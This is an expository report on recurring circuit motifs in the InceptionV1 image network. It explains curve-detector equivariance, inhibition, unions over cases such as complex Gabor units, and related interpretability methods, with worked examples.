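# Recurring Wiring Patterns in Image Networks: Unions over Cases, Inhibition and Pose Invariance

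## InceptionV1, its detectors, and what a circuit motif is

A circuit motif is a wiring pattern that recurs inside a neural network. The idea comes from a group at OpenAI, including Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, who tried to work out what each connection in the image classifier InceptionV1 did. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count this work among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations behind a network's behaviour. Most work in the field is now on language models, but the motifs were found in an image network, and understanding them takes some knowledge of how that network is built.

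### The network

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet, as an entry in that year's ImageNet competition. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and assigns it to one of 1,000 classes. Roughly a hundred of the classes are kinds of dog, which is why so many of the network's neurons respond to snouts, fur and floppy ears. It has 22 layers with adjustable parameters and about 6.8 million parameters, far fewer than current models have and few enough for a few people to work through by hand.

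The first three layers, conv2d0 to conv2d2, run in sequence. Nine "Inception modules" follow, which interpretability researchers call mixed3a to mixed5b. Inside each module, the data take four parallel routes. Three apply filters that cover 1×1, 3×3 or 5×5 positions, and the fourth takes the maximum over a small neighbourhood. The module then stacks the four outputs into a single layer.

| Layer | Channels | Grid of positions |
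|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 112×112 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 56×56 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 56×56 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 28×28 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 28×28 |
| mixed4a, 4b, 4c | 512 each | 14×14 |
| mixed4d | 528 | 14×14 |
| mixed4e | 832 | 14×14 |
| mixed5a | 832 | 7×7 |
| mixed5b | 1,024 | 7×7 |

The grid shrinks as the number of channels grows, so a late neuron summarizes a much larger part of the image than an early one. After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over the whole image, and a last layer turns the 1,024 averages into class scores. The researchers call the first five layers, which have 1,056 channels in total, "early vision."

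### Neurons and their weights

Researchers in this field use "neuron", "unit" and "channel" for the same thing: one detector, which the network applies at every position of the image. A label such as 4e:55 means channel 55 of layer mixed4e. At a position p, a neuron computes a weighted sum of what the previous layer found around p and sets the result to zero if it is negative:

a(p) = ReLU( b + Σ W_c(d) · x_c(p + d) ), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

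Here x_c is the activation of channel c in the previous layer, d runs over the positions in the filter's window, b is a constant, and the sum covers every channel and every d. The W's are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Since ReLU leaves no negative activations, activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

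The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) fix one input channel and one output channel, which leaves a two-dimensional grid of numbers, such as 5×5, that can be viewed as an image. The grid shows where, relative to the later neuron's position, the earlier feature excites or inhibits that neuron. If the left-hand columns are positive and the right-hand columns negative, the later neuron fires most when the earlier feature lies to its left.

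We can't interpret such a grid until we know what the two neurons detect. Researchers have long printed pictures of first-layer weights, which are easier to interpret because their inputs are red, green and blue pixel values. In deeper layers, the inputs are other neurons that also need explaining. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on the project, Olah compared this to a program in which every variable has lost its name, and concluded that we have to understand the neurons before the weights.

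### Putting names to neurons

The researchers mostly used two sources of evidence to name a neuron. One is dataset examples, which are ImageNet photographs that make the neuron fire. The other is feature visualization, which *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) developed into a practical method. It starts from random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change for the neuron to fire more strongly, changes the image slightly in that direction, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but shows a person very little. The method therefore adds constraints, such as penalizing fine detail, or slightly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image between steps so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes remain.

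Photographs that activate a neuron also contain whatever happens to accompany the thing it responds to. A neuron that fires on pictures of dog heads could be a head detector, a snout detector with a wide field of view or a detector of some special fur, and the photographs alone may not distinguish these. Everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the activation. For neuron 4b:409, the optimized image showed eyes, snout and fur in a head-like arrangement, which favours the view that it is a head detector.

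But optimization usually returns one extreme example and can miss the rest of what a neuron responds to. A single visualization of channel 143 in mixed4a suggested that it detected the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once and optimized them to differ from each other, some had no eyes, and the neuron looked more like a detector of fur texture. The photographs supported this reading, and one showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

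Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well synthetic feature visualizations help people predict what activates a channel in InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a channel and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with natural photographs, which the experimenters had included only as a baseline. The task was easy by design, since the two new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's activation range.

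With a single reference image, the scores fell to 65% for synthetic pictures and 73% for natural ones. This matters for the circuit diagrams in the project's articles in Distill, an online journal, because the diagrams usually represent each neuron with one synthetic picture. The researchers compare this picture to a variable name, and it works as shorthand, but it is weak evidence for an interpretation on its own. For the most important circuits, the researchers added other tests, such as drawing artificial stimuli or editing weights and checking whether the network's behaviour changed as predicted.

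### Multiplying out the bottleneck

The architecture's bottleneck layers are another obstacle. A 5×5 filter over hundreds of channels takes a lot of computation, so the Inception modules first reduce the input to fewer channels with a 1×1 convolution, called the bottleneck. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch compresses the 256 channels of mixed3a into 32 and computes its 96 outputs from those. This takes about 85,000 weights, where a direct connection would take 614,000. The 32 intermediate channels have to carry so much information that each tends to respond to a mixture of things, which makes them hard to name.

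The researchers therefore skip them. Write B(c,k) for the weight from input channel c to bottleneck channel k, and S(d,k) for the weight from k, at offset d, to the neuron of interest. The "expanded" weight from c to that neuron is then

E_c(d) = Σ B(c,k) · S(d,k), summed over k.

The calculation gives one grid per pair of meaningful neurons, as if the bottleneck were not there. Nearly all the weight pictures of InceptionV1's curve and shape detectors are made this way. The formula would be exact if the bottleneck only added and multiplied, but it also applies a ReLU, which the calculation ignores. Wherever a bottleneck channel's sum is negative, the real network passes on zero, while the expanded weights pass on the negative number. In *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the project, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) acknowledge the omission but still find it useful to treat the two steps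 as one matrix.

Across longer distances the same shortcut can be badly misleading, as Voss and colleagues show with channel 345 of mixed3b, which detects object boundaries. The channel receives input from neurons that fire when fine texture lies on one side and a smooth area on the other, and it accepts texture on either side. If l and r are the amounts of texture on the left and right, the channel computes, in simplified form, ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l), which is the size of the difference between them. Without the ReLUs, the expression becomes (l − r) + (r − l), which is always zero. The expanded weights from two layers back therefore cancel, which makes fine texture look irrelevant to the boundary detector although it matters a great deal. Multiplying through too many layers can thus hide one of the patterns this report examines, the merging of opposite cases into one detector.

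The selection of weights is a milder concern. Each neuron has hundreds of inputs, and the researchers generally look at those with the largest weights. Voss and colleagues write that they do not know how much the many smaller ones matter.

### Features, circuits and families

Olah and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Very often the combination is just one neuron, such as a curve detector. Barez and colleagues now use a stricter definition, under which a feature's activation must predict the presence of some concept, and turning the feature up or down must produce a corresponding change in the model's behaviour. They leave open whether features are directions or something more complicated.

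In the 2020 usage, a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, such as several curve detectors in one layer and the circle detector they feed in the next. In work on language models, the nodes of a circuit are often large components such as attention heads. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) describes how that research has converged on finding the smallest set of connections responsible for a given behaviour, whereas the early vision work started from neurons. The motifs below are patterns in circuits in the 2020 sense, where one can identify individual weights.

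Many neurons in InceptionV1 are near-copies of one another. A family is a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, as the curve detectors of mixed3b detect curves at different angles. Two terms from mathematics describe how such sets behave. Let x be an image, g a transformation such as a rotation, and f the function that turns an image into activations. Then f is equivariant if

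f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every g in the set of transformations. Transforming the image first and computing the activations afterwards gives the same result as computing first and transforming the activations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, use ten curve detectors as their example. There f(x) is a list of ten numbers, one for each detector, and turning the image by a tenth of a circle moves every number one place along the list. A unit is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x): a circle detector fires just as strongly after the image has turned.

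The network is equivariant to translation by design. A convolution applies the same detector everywhere, so moving an object across the image moves the activations with it. The architecture does not require rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies of a detector. Those emerged in training, and their equivariance is only approximate. Some families of detectors have missing members, and some vary in ways that hardly count as image transformations, such as the length of a dog's snout.

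Not every neuron fits into a family. Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things; the standard example, 4e:55, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret, because the single weight between two neurons with five meanings each combines 25 possible connections that can't be separated from that number alone. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) defines as representing more features than a layer has dimensions by storing them as overlapping combinations of neurons. The main tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the network's first five layers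 and recovered features that had not been visible in any single neuron.

### Motifs

Olah and colleagues define a circuit motif as "a recurring, abstract pattern found in circuits", and they name three. The first is equivariance, which they had seen in the curve detectors, where the weights rotate along with the feature. The second is "unioning over cases", in which the network detects several cases separately and then feeds them into one unit that responds to any of them, as it does with left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The third is superposition. Their evidence for it is a car feature that one layer represents in a single neuron and the next layer spreads over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

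The term "motif" comes from systems biology, where it means a small wiring pattern that occurs more often than it would by chance in a network, such as a network of genes that regulate each other. Nikita Obidin and Nick Barry introduced Cammarata to the idea, and Cammarata brought it into the project.

Motifs were appealing because understanding a pattern once would help with every circuit that contained it. Olah and colleagues thought that motifs might eventually matter more than any individual circuit, but they had not counted them. Olah said in the talk that biologists can search for motifs systematically because their graphs are very sparse, and that it was an open question whether a similar search would work for neural networks. He estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. The list of motifs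 therefore contains patterns that a few careful researchers noticed in the best-understood part of one network.

The three entries also differ in kind. A union over cases is a small wiring diagram. Equivariance is a symmetry that can run through a whole layer, and Olah and colleagues call it both a motif and a larger-scale "structural phenomenon", common in some layers and rare in others. Superposition concerns how features share neurons.

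Inhibition is not on the list, which is odd because the project's first motif involved it. According to the credits of *Zoom In*, Gabriel Goh, another member of the OpenAI group, discovered "the first of what we now call motifs", which was the use of negative weights for specialization, or making a detector more selective. Two of the three named examples also use negative weights. Curve detectors inhibit later detectors of the opposite orientation, and the left-facing and right-facing dog pathways inhibit each other before they merge.

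## Curve detectors: rotated copies of one feature with matching weights

The ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b are probably the most closely studied neurons in InceptionV1, and they are the standard example of equivariance. Each fires for an arc facing a particular direction, such as the top or left side of a circle, and fires less as the arc turns away from that direction. An arch turned upside down becomes a bowl, which excites a different detector, so the family has to cover all 360 degrees. Line detectors only have to cover 180 degrees, because a straight line looks the same after half a turn.

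### Rotating the stimulus

If the ten neurons detect one feature at different angles, rotating an image should make them fire one after another. Distill researchers rotated images that made one curve detector fire and recorded the whole family's responses. Each neuron's response peaked at its preferred angle and fell off on either side, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started.

Photographs contain much besides curves, so the researchers also drew artificial arcs and varied their direction and radius. Some of these drawings activated a neuron 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the neurons responded to a wide range of radii. They also responded partially to straight edges, which one can think of as arcs of infinite radius. But barely visible changes in angle or radius sometimes changed a neuron's activation by several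 standard deviations.

For one of the ten, 3b:379, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, sampling across the neuron's range of activation. The strongest activations came from arcs in the preferred orientation, and weaker ones from arcs that were too flat or slightly turned. The lowest pre-ReLU values came from arcs more than 45 degrees off, so a wrongly oriented curve actively lowers the neuron's input. Good and imperfect curves together accounted for about 55% of the neuron's total activation over the dataset. This figure may understate the role of curves, because many of the images labelled as unrelated turned out to contain faint ones.

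### From early curves to later ones

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four successive layers. Those in mixed3a also fire weakly for arcs that face the opposite way, but the ten in mixed3b, the next layer, do not. To see how the mixed3a detectors feed the mixed3b ones, Olah and colleagues picked four orientations about 90 degrees apart and compared the weights between all sixteen pairs.

In a later detector that responds most to an arch, the weight grid for the early arch detector has positive values in a band along the arch's tangent, which is horizontal at the top. A long arc contains shorter stretches that look like arcs facing the same way, and each is evidence for the whole. The grid for the early bowl detector has negative values along the tangent. For a later detector that responds most to the left side of a circle, the early left-side detector excites it and the early right-side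 detector inhibits it. Both bands run vertically, so the whole pattern has rotated by 90 degrees along with the feature.

The symmetry can be written as

W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)).

Here a is a neuron in the earlier layer, b is a neuron in the later layer, and W(a→b) is the weight from a to b. T is a transformation, such as a quarter turn, and T(a) is the neuron that detects the transformed version of what a detects. According to the equation, the weight depends only on how the two features relate. The weight from an early arch detector to a later arch detector is therefore the same as the weight from an early bowl detector to a later bowl detector.

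Between two convolutional neurons there is a whole grid of weights, so the grid has to turn as well. If d is a position in the grid and R rotates positions in the same way that T rotates features, the full version is

W(a→b)(d) = W(T(a)→T(b))(R·d).

Convolution guarantees the corresponding equation for shifts, but for rotations it is a product of training and holds only approximately.

When the weights satisfy this equation, a family in one layer can give rise to a family in the next. Suppose the image rotates and every activation moves to the matching neuron, so that the new activation x′(T(a)) equals the old activation x(a). In the next layer, neuron T(b) now sums W(T(a)→T(b)) · x′(T(a)) over all a. By the symmetry, this equals the sum of W(a→b) · x(a), which is what b computed before the rotation. If the two neurons also have the same constant term, T(b) fires as b did.

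### A worked example

The following invented weights ignore position but have the structure just described. The weight is +1 between detectors of the same orientation, −0.25 between neighbours 90 degrees apart, and −0.5 between opposites.

| Early detector | Later 0° | Later 90° | Later 180° | Later 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 90° | −0.25 | +1 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
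| 180° | −0.5 | −0.25 | +1 | −0.25 |
| 270° | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, so three numbers determine all sixteen weights.

An arc at 0° might excite the early detectors by (1, 0.4, 0, 0.4): strongly at 0°, weakly on either side, and not at all at 180°. The later detectors compute

- 0°: 1 − 0.25·0.4 − 0.5·0 − 0.25·0.4 = 0.8
- 90°: −0.25·1 + 0.4 − 0.25·0 − 0.5·0.4 = −0.05
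- 180°: −0.5·1 − 0.25·0.4 + 0 − 0.25·0.4 = −0.7
- 270°: −0.25·1 − 0.5·0.4 − 0.25·0 + 0.4 = −0.05

The ReLU sets the negative values to zero and leaves (0.8, 0, 0, 0), a narrower response than the early layer's. If the arc turns by 90 degrees, the input becomes (0.4, 1, 0.4, 0) and the output becomes (0, 0.8, 0, 0), so the activity moves one place along the list, as equivariance requires.

The same weights also remove the kind of false response found in mixed3a. If the early 180° detector fires at 0.2 for an arc that faces the other way, the later 180° detector still receives −0.5, and the output is (0.7, 0, 0, 0).

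Olah and colleagues also found such families for transformations other than rotation. Circle detectors come in several sizes, usually in different layers. Mirrored pairs are common in the middle of the network. Some colour detectors respond to one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it, and they come in versions for different hues. For these, T is a turn of the colour wheel. In the circuit the researchers show, each later detector is excited by the same hue and inhibited by slightly different hues, while very different hues have weights near zero. Among the curve detectors, inhibition came from the opposite orientation. The symmetry requires equal relations to have equal weights, but it does not determine which relations excite and which inhibit.

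### Where orientation comes from

Both layers in the curve circuit contain oriented detectors, but a family of oriented detectors can also arise from inputs that have no orientation. The clearest case is the high-low frequency detectors, fifteen neurons in mixed3a that fire when one side has fine detail and the other has a smooth or coarse pattern, for example where a sharply focused hummingbird meets a blurred background.

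In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) drew images with a fine, high-frequency pattern in one half and a coarse, low-frequency pattern in the other. They rotated these images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle.

The detectors' orientation appears to come from the spatial arrangement of their weights rather than from oriented neurons in the layer below, conv2d2. Every detector gets its strongest inputs from the same two clusters of neurons, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to coarse texture. The detectors differ in where the weights from these clusters are positive and where they are negative. A detector for fine detail on the left receives excitation from the fine-texture cluster on the left and inhibition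 from it on the right, and the coarse-texture cluster has the reverse pattern.

To check that the clusters were real, Schubert and colleagues approximated the weights from each conv2d2 channel c to each detector h by a sum of two products:

W(c→h)(d) ≈ H(c) · P_h(d) + L(c) · Q_h(d).

H(c) and L(c) are nonnegative and measure how much channel c belongs to the high-frequency and low-frequency groups. The spatial patterns P_h and Q_h can have either sign. Since all the detectors share H and L, any difference between two detectors must be in their spatial patterns. These patterns were nearly opposite, with P_h negative where Q_h is positive, and they rotated from one detector to the next. In the notation above, T(a) = a for a texture detector without orientation, and the symmetry reduces to one grid that rotates with the later neuron.

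In a further test with images that contained a single frequency at different angles, the two groups responded to the frequency and mostly ignored the angle. There was at least one exception. Channel 181 of conv2d2 is a texture contrast detector with its own spatial structure, but its weights to one of the detectors follow the high-frequency pattern.

The same analysis also found a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, so the arrangement is not specific to InceptionV1. InceptionV1's bottleneck forces the weights through a small number of channels, which could make two clean factors more likely, but some of these other networks have no such bottleneck. High-low frequency detectors also appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

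### Writing the circuit by hand

Curve detectors take more steps to build. Edge filters combine into detectors for short lines, which combine into detectors for longer lines and early curves. Those combine into the curve detectors in mixed3b. At each step, the positive weights run along the tangent of the shape being detected. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Curve Circuits* by using it to write their own curve-detecting network.

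Olah called the result a "clean room reimplementation", meaning that the researchers set the weights from their understanding of the algorithm, without copying the trained ones. A small Python program filled in around 50,000 parameters for hundreds of neurons across five layers. Symmetry makes this manageable, because a person can work out one connection and rotate it to get the others. When the researchers showed synthetic arcs to both networks, the responses of the hand-written neurons approximately matched those of the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

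The working hand-written detector is much better evidence than a plausible interpretation of pictures of the weights, because a vague or mistaken account would probably not have produced it. It shows that the described algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but the trained network may do other things as well. In particular, the hand-written version lacks the original's tolerance for colours and textures, a difference that would show up on photographs but not on clean drawings of arcs.

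### A network with compulsory copies

Olah and colleagues also considered architectures that tie weights together so that the symmetry equation holds exactly for rotations, just as convolution makes it hold for shifts. If the researchers had understood InceptionV1's families correctly, such a network should learn similar ones.

The researchers trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 on ImageNet. Half of its units had to come in 16 rotated copies, 22.5 degrees apart, and the other half had to be insensitive to rotation. They made no effort to tune it, and called its test accuracy "abysmal". It still learned counterparts of many of the large families in mixed3b, including detectors of curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps (which they call divots), and fur that parts in a particular direction.

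The experiment tests which features the network learns, not whether they come in rotated copies, since the architecture imposed the copies. The researchers count the match as a successful and fairly non-trivial prediction. That seems right, but they matched the families by looking at pictures, and they report "many" counterparts rather than a proportion. The network's low accuracy also makes it hard to know whether a well-trained equivariant network would learn the same features.

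### Measuring rotated copies in other networks

Visual matching leaves room for wishful thinking, and it doesn't scale. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, replaced it with a score. They rotate an image X by g, record the map of activations that a channel c produces, and look for the channel whose map for the original image, once rotated, matches it best:

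E(c, g) = max over c′ of correlation( f(g·X)_c , g·f(X)_c′ ).

If the best match is another channel, the network has a rotated copy of c. If the best match is c itself, c is invariant to the rotation. A second score measures only this self-match, so the gap between the two scores indicates how much the network relies on rotated copies.

Researchers trained a seven-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits, leaving out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because of their rotational similarities. In the early and middle layers, the equivariance score was much higher than the self-match. The scores in these layers hardly changed when the training digits were rotated by random quarter turns, or when the network had to report the rotation as well as the digit. The rotated copies in the early layers therefore don't seem to depend on a task that requires them.

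Bruintjes and colleagues also examined six pretrained ImageNet models. The four convolutional networks had more rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers than the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, which do not use standard convolutional layers. Rotation equivariance before the final pooling step correlated only weakly with accuracy, although six models are very few for such a comparison.

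The method handles only quarter turns, because other angles do not map the grid of positions onto itself. Also, the best match among all channels cannot be worse than a channel's match with itself, so part of the gap between the scores is built into the comparison.

### Finding families automatically

A score for a whole layer doesn't identify the families in it. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, developed a way to find them without sorting through neurons by hand. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct several sets of activations at once. It was designed to compare layers or models, but Gorton used it to compare 32 transformed versions of the same image (16 rotations and their mirror images).

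The encoder reads the mixed3b activations for the untransformed image only, and the decoder has to predict the activations for all 32 versions. Each feature's dictionary vector therefore consists of 32 blocks, one per transformation. A block describes the activations that go with the feature once the image has undergone that transformation. To rotate a feature, one shifts its blocks around in a circle. This gives a natural measure of similarity between features i and j, with dictionary vectors v_i and v_j:

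S(i, j) = max over g of cos( v_i , g·v_j ).

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. If j is a rotated or mirrored copy of i, some rearrangement of the blocks nearly aligns the vectors, so S is close to 1.

When Gorton plotted the features by this measure, they formed clusters that largely corresponded to the families the Distill researchers had described. One cluster, of divots and corners, ran from angular shapes to curved ones. A standard sparse autoencoder on the same layer also produced structure within families, but the borders between families were less distinct. The blocks of a single feature also show its symmetry. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after 180 degrees.

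These results are encouraging but largely qualitative. The similarity measure ignores orientation, so it was bound to group rotated copies together. The separation between different families is more informative, but Gorton judged it by eye. She also chose a layer with well-known families, which is sensible for a first test but means that the results mostly repeat earlier findings.

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, go further and remove orientation from the features. They assume that rotating an image multiplies a layer's activations by roughly the same matrix M whatever the image contains, so that ψ(g·x) ≈ M·ψ(x), where g is the rotation and ψ(x) is the vector of activations for image x. For a perfect family of ten curve detectors, M would shift every activation one place along the list. In general, M can mix neurons in any way, so a layer can be equivariant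 in this sense without containing recognizable copies.

The table shows how much of the variance in the rotated activations a learned M explained for quarter turns, and how much the assumption that the activations do not change explained.

| Images | Network | Learned matrix | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | Convolutional autoencoder | 0.993 | 0.176 |
| Drawn shapes | Fully connected autoencoder | 0.998 | 0.668 |
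| Drawn shapes | Vision Transformer | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| Galaxies | ZooBot | 0.942 | 0.908 |
| Blood cells | DinoBloom | 0.883 | 0.777 |

The convolutional autoencoder supports the assumption most clearly, since its activations changed greatly and one matrix accounted for almost all of the change. The Vision Transformer's 0.981 is weaker evidence because its activations barely changed.

Erdogan and Lucic then train a sparse autoencoder to give the same features for every orientation of an image, and use M to restore the orientation. One feature can represent a whole family of rotated copies, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder needs a separate feature for each angle. The number of parameters stays the same however many rotations there are, whereas a group crosscoder's dictionary grows with each added rotation.

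To test how useful the features were, they trained simple classifiers to read properties such as a shape's identity and position, or the type of a blood cell, from each autoencoder's output. Their method gave more accurate classifiers than standard sparse autoencoders and group crosscoders on all three kinds of images. It often reconstructed the original activations less well, which they take as a reason not to judge such tools by reconstruction error. They worked only with quarter turns and flips, and did not study InceptionV1, so the method has not been tested on features whose orientations are as closely spaced as those of the curve detectors.

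### Gaps and uneven copies

The network's curve detectors are less regular than the mathematics of groups suggests. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, so no two could differ by exactly 90 degrees. Olah and colleagues found four spaced roughly 90 degrees apart, so either the spacing is uneven or the angles are imprecise. The measured responses leave two large gaps on one side of the circle and smaller ones on the other. Neurons that respond to curves in two different directions help cover the gaps, and Gorton found further curve features there that no single neuron represents.

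The copies also differ in detail. Olah and colleagues warn that one member of a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which someone would miss by studying a single member and generalizing to the rest. If the weight from the early 0° detector to the later 90° detector in the worked example were −0.1 instead of −0.25, the later 90° detector would receive +0.1 for an arc at 0° and fire, while its counterpart at 270° would not. Small irregularities can matter when a sum lies close to the ReLU's threshold.

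The researchers say they picked the four curve detectors in the published diagrams for their clean weights and even spacing, to make the circuit as simple and instructive as possible, and that they picked the colour detectors for the same reason. They mention other colour detectors with more complicated weights. The diagrams therefore explain the pattern well, but they are poor evidence of how closely a typical member of a family follows it.

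Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the division into separate detectors is itself misleading. Their method looks for small groups of directions, called blocks, instead of single directions. Applied to InceptionV1, it found one block that stays active for curves of every orientation. As a drawn arc turns through an angle θ, the block's contribution to the activations traces a closed loop, which they break down into waves:

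m(θ) = Σ [ u_k · cos(kθ) + v_k · sin(kθ) ], summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …,

where the u's and v's are fixed vectors. The wave with k = 1 repeats after a full turn and accounts for 59% of the block's variance. The wave with k = 2 repeats after 180 degrees, so it cannot distinguish an arch from a bowl, and it accounts for 18%. The wave with k = 3 accounts for another 12%.

On this view, orientation is continuous, and each curve neuron responds to one stretch of the loop. The gaps are then places where no neuron happens to respond strongly, and having ten neurons rather than nine or twelve has no special importance. Rotating a curve by any angle moves the activations along the loop, so the symmetry between copies is a coarse version of a continuous symmetry.

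A sum of enough waves can describe any closed loop, so the three waves are not quite as striking as they may appear. Fel and colleagues therefore compared the result with a random baseline and found it far from chance. They also conclude that the many separate curve features in a sparse autoencoder are an artefact of the method. That conclusion is harder to extend to the neurons, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately and the next layer's weights connect to those ten outputs, whatever smooth shape they trace together.

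## Early edge and colour detectors: merging copies into one invariant unit

A family of copies preserves details that later layers may not need. An outline detector, for example, should respond whether an object is darker or lighter than its background. InceptionV1 starts to discard this difference in its second layer, conv2d1, where some units respond to edges at a particular orientation whichever side is dark. The Distill researchers call these complex Gabor units and describe them as an early union over cases.

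### Filters in opposite pairs

A Gabor filter is a grid of weights shaped like a wave that fades out from its centre. If u runs across the stripes of the wave and v runs along them, the weights follow

G(u, v) = exp( −(u² + v²) / 2σ² ) · cos( 2πu/λ + φ ).

Here λ is the wavelength, σ sets how quickly the wave fades, and φ, the phase, shifts the stripes sideways. The filter multiplies each pixel by the weight at its position and sums the results. The sum is large and positive when light parts of the image fall on positive stripes and dark parts on negative ones. Most of the 64 channels in the first layer, conv2d0, are either roughly Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other.

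When an edge gives a Gabor filter a positive sum, swapping light and dark makes the sum negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. A single filter therefore misses edges of the opposite polarity, and networks tend to learn a second filter with all the signs reversed. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, looked for such pairs in AlexNet, an older image classifier. For each first-layer filter, they found the filter most nearly opposite to it. The two were often close to exact opposites, much closer than the best matches among random filters. The effect faded in deeper layers.

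To test whether the ReLU was responsible, they replaced it with a function that outputs both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), so that one filter covers both polarities. The opposite pairs disappeared, as the explanation predicts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with this function and half the usual number of filters had an average error rate of 9.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original. It also had half as many parameters, so the original network apparently used many of its parameters for duplicate filters.

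### From opposite filters to an absolute value

Suppose a filter's sum for some edge is g. The opposite filter's sum is then −g, and a unit that receives both with a weight of 1 computes

ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g) = |g|.

An edge with g = +3 gives 3 + 0 = 3, and the same edge with light and dark swapped gives 0 + 3 = 3. One filter alone would give 3 for the first edge and 0 for the second. The boundary detector described earlier merges its two directions of texture change in the same way.

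The pair still misses edges in some positions. If light and dark fall equally on the positive and negative stripes, g is zero and neither filter fires. A second pair, with its stripes shifted sideways by a quarter of a wavelength, detects these missed edges. If a pattern of matching stripes drifts across the filters, and φ now denotes the pattern's position in its cycle, the original filter's sum is cos φ and the shifted filter's is sin φ. All four filters together therefore give |cos φ| + |sin φ|.

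| Position φ | One filter | Opposite pair | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 135° | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The combined output of the two pairs stays between 1 and about 1.41 wherever the stripes are, whereas a single pair's output drops to zero twice per cycle.

This idealized model assumes equal weights, exactly opposite filters and pure stripes, while a real edge contains many wavelengths at once. Complex Gabor units also receive input from filters at slightly different orientations, which makes them tolerant of small rotations.

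The model also leaves out max pooling. In the architecture that Szegedy and colleagues describe, a layer between conv2d0 and conv2d1 keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*, prove that under certain conditions this step can do much the same job as the shifted pair. When stripes drift across the image, the filter's responses form a wave that drifts too. If the pooling window always contains a point near a crest, its maximum barely changes. This works only for some frequencies and orientations, since a window can be too small to contain a crest, or the crest can fall between grid points.

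Some of conv2d1's tolerance to position may therefore come from pooling rather than learned weights. Pooling helps less with polarity. Reversing a single isolated edge turns the main peak of the filter's response into a trough, so max pooling can pick up only the weaker peaks on either side. A filter with the opposite polarity remains useful for such edges.

### Complex cells in the brain

The name "complex Gabor" refers to the complex cells of the primary visual cortex, which Hubel and Wiesel identified in cats about sixty years ago and distinguished from simple cells. A simple cell has separate light and dark regions and responds only when a stripe or edge lies in the right place. A complex cell also prefers one orientation, but it responds to stripes in a wide range of positions.

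The classic account is the energy model, which squares the outputs of two filters a quarter-cycle apart and adds them. For drifting stripes this gives cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, a constant response. Lian, Almasi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*, point out that the model can also be viewed as a complex cell that receives input from four simple cells. Quaia and Krauzlis (2024), in *Object recognition in primates*, use a version without squaring that adds the ReLU outputs of filters at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, which gives the |cos φ| + |sin φ| model above.

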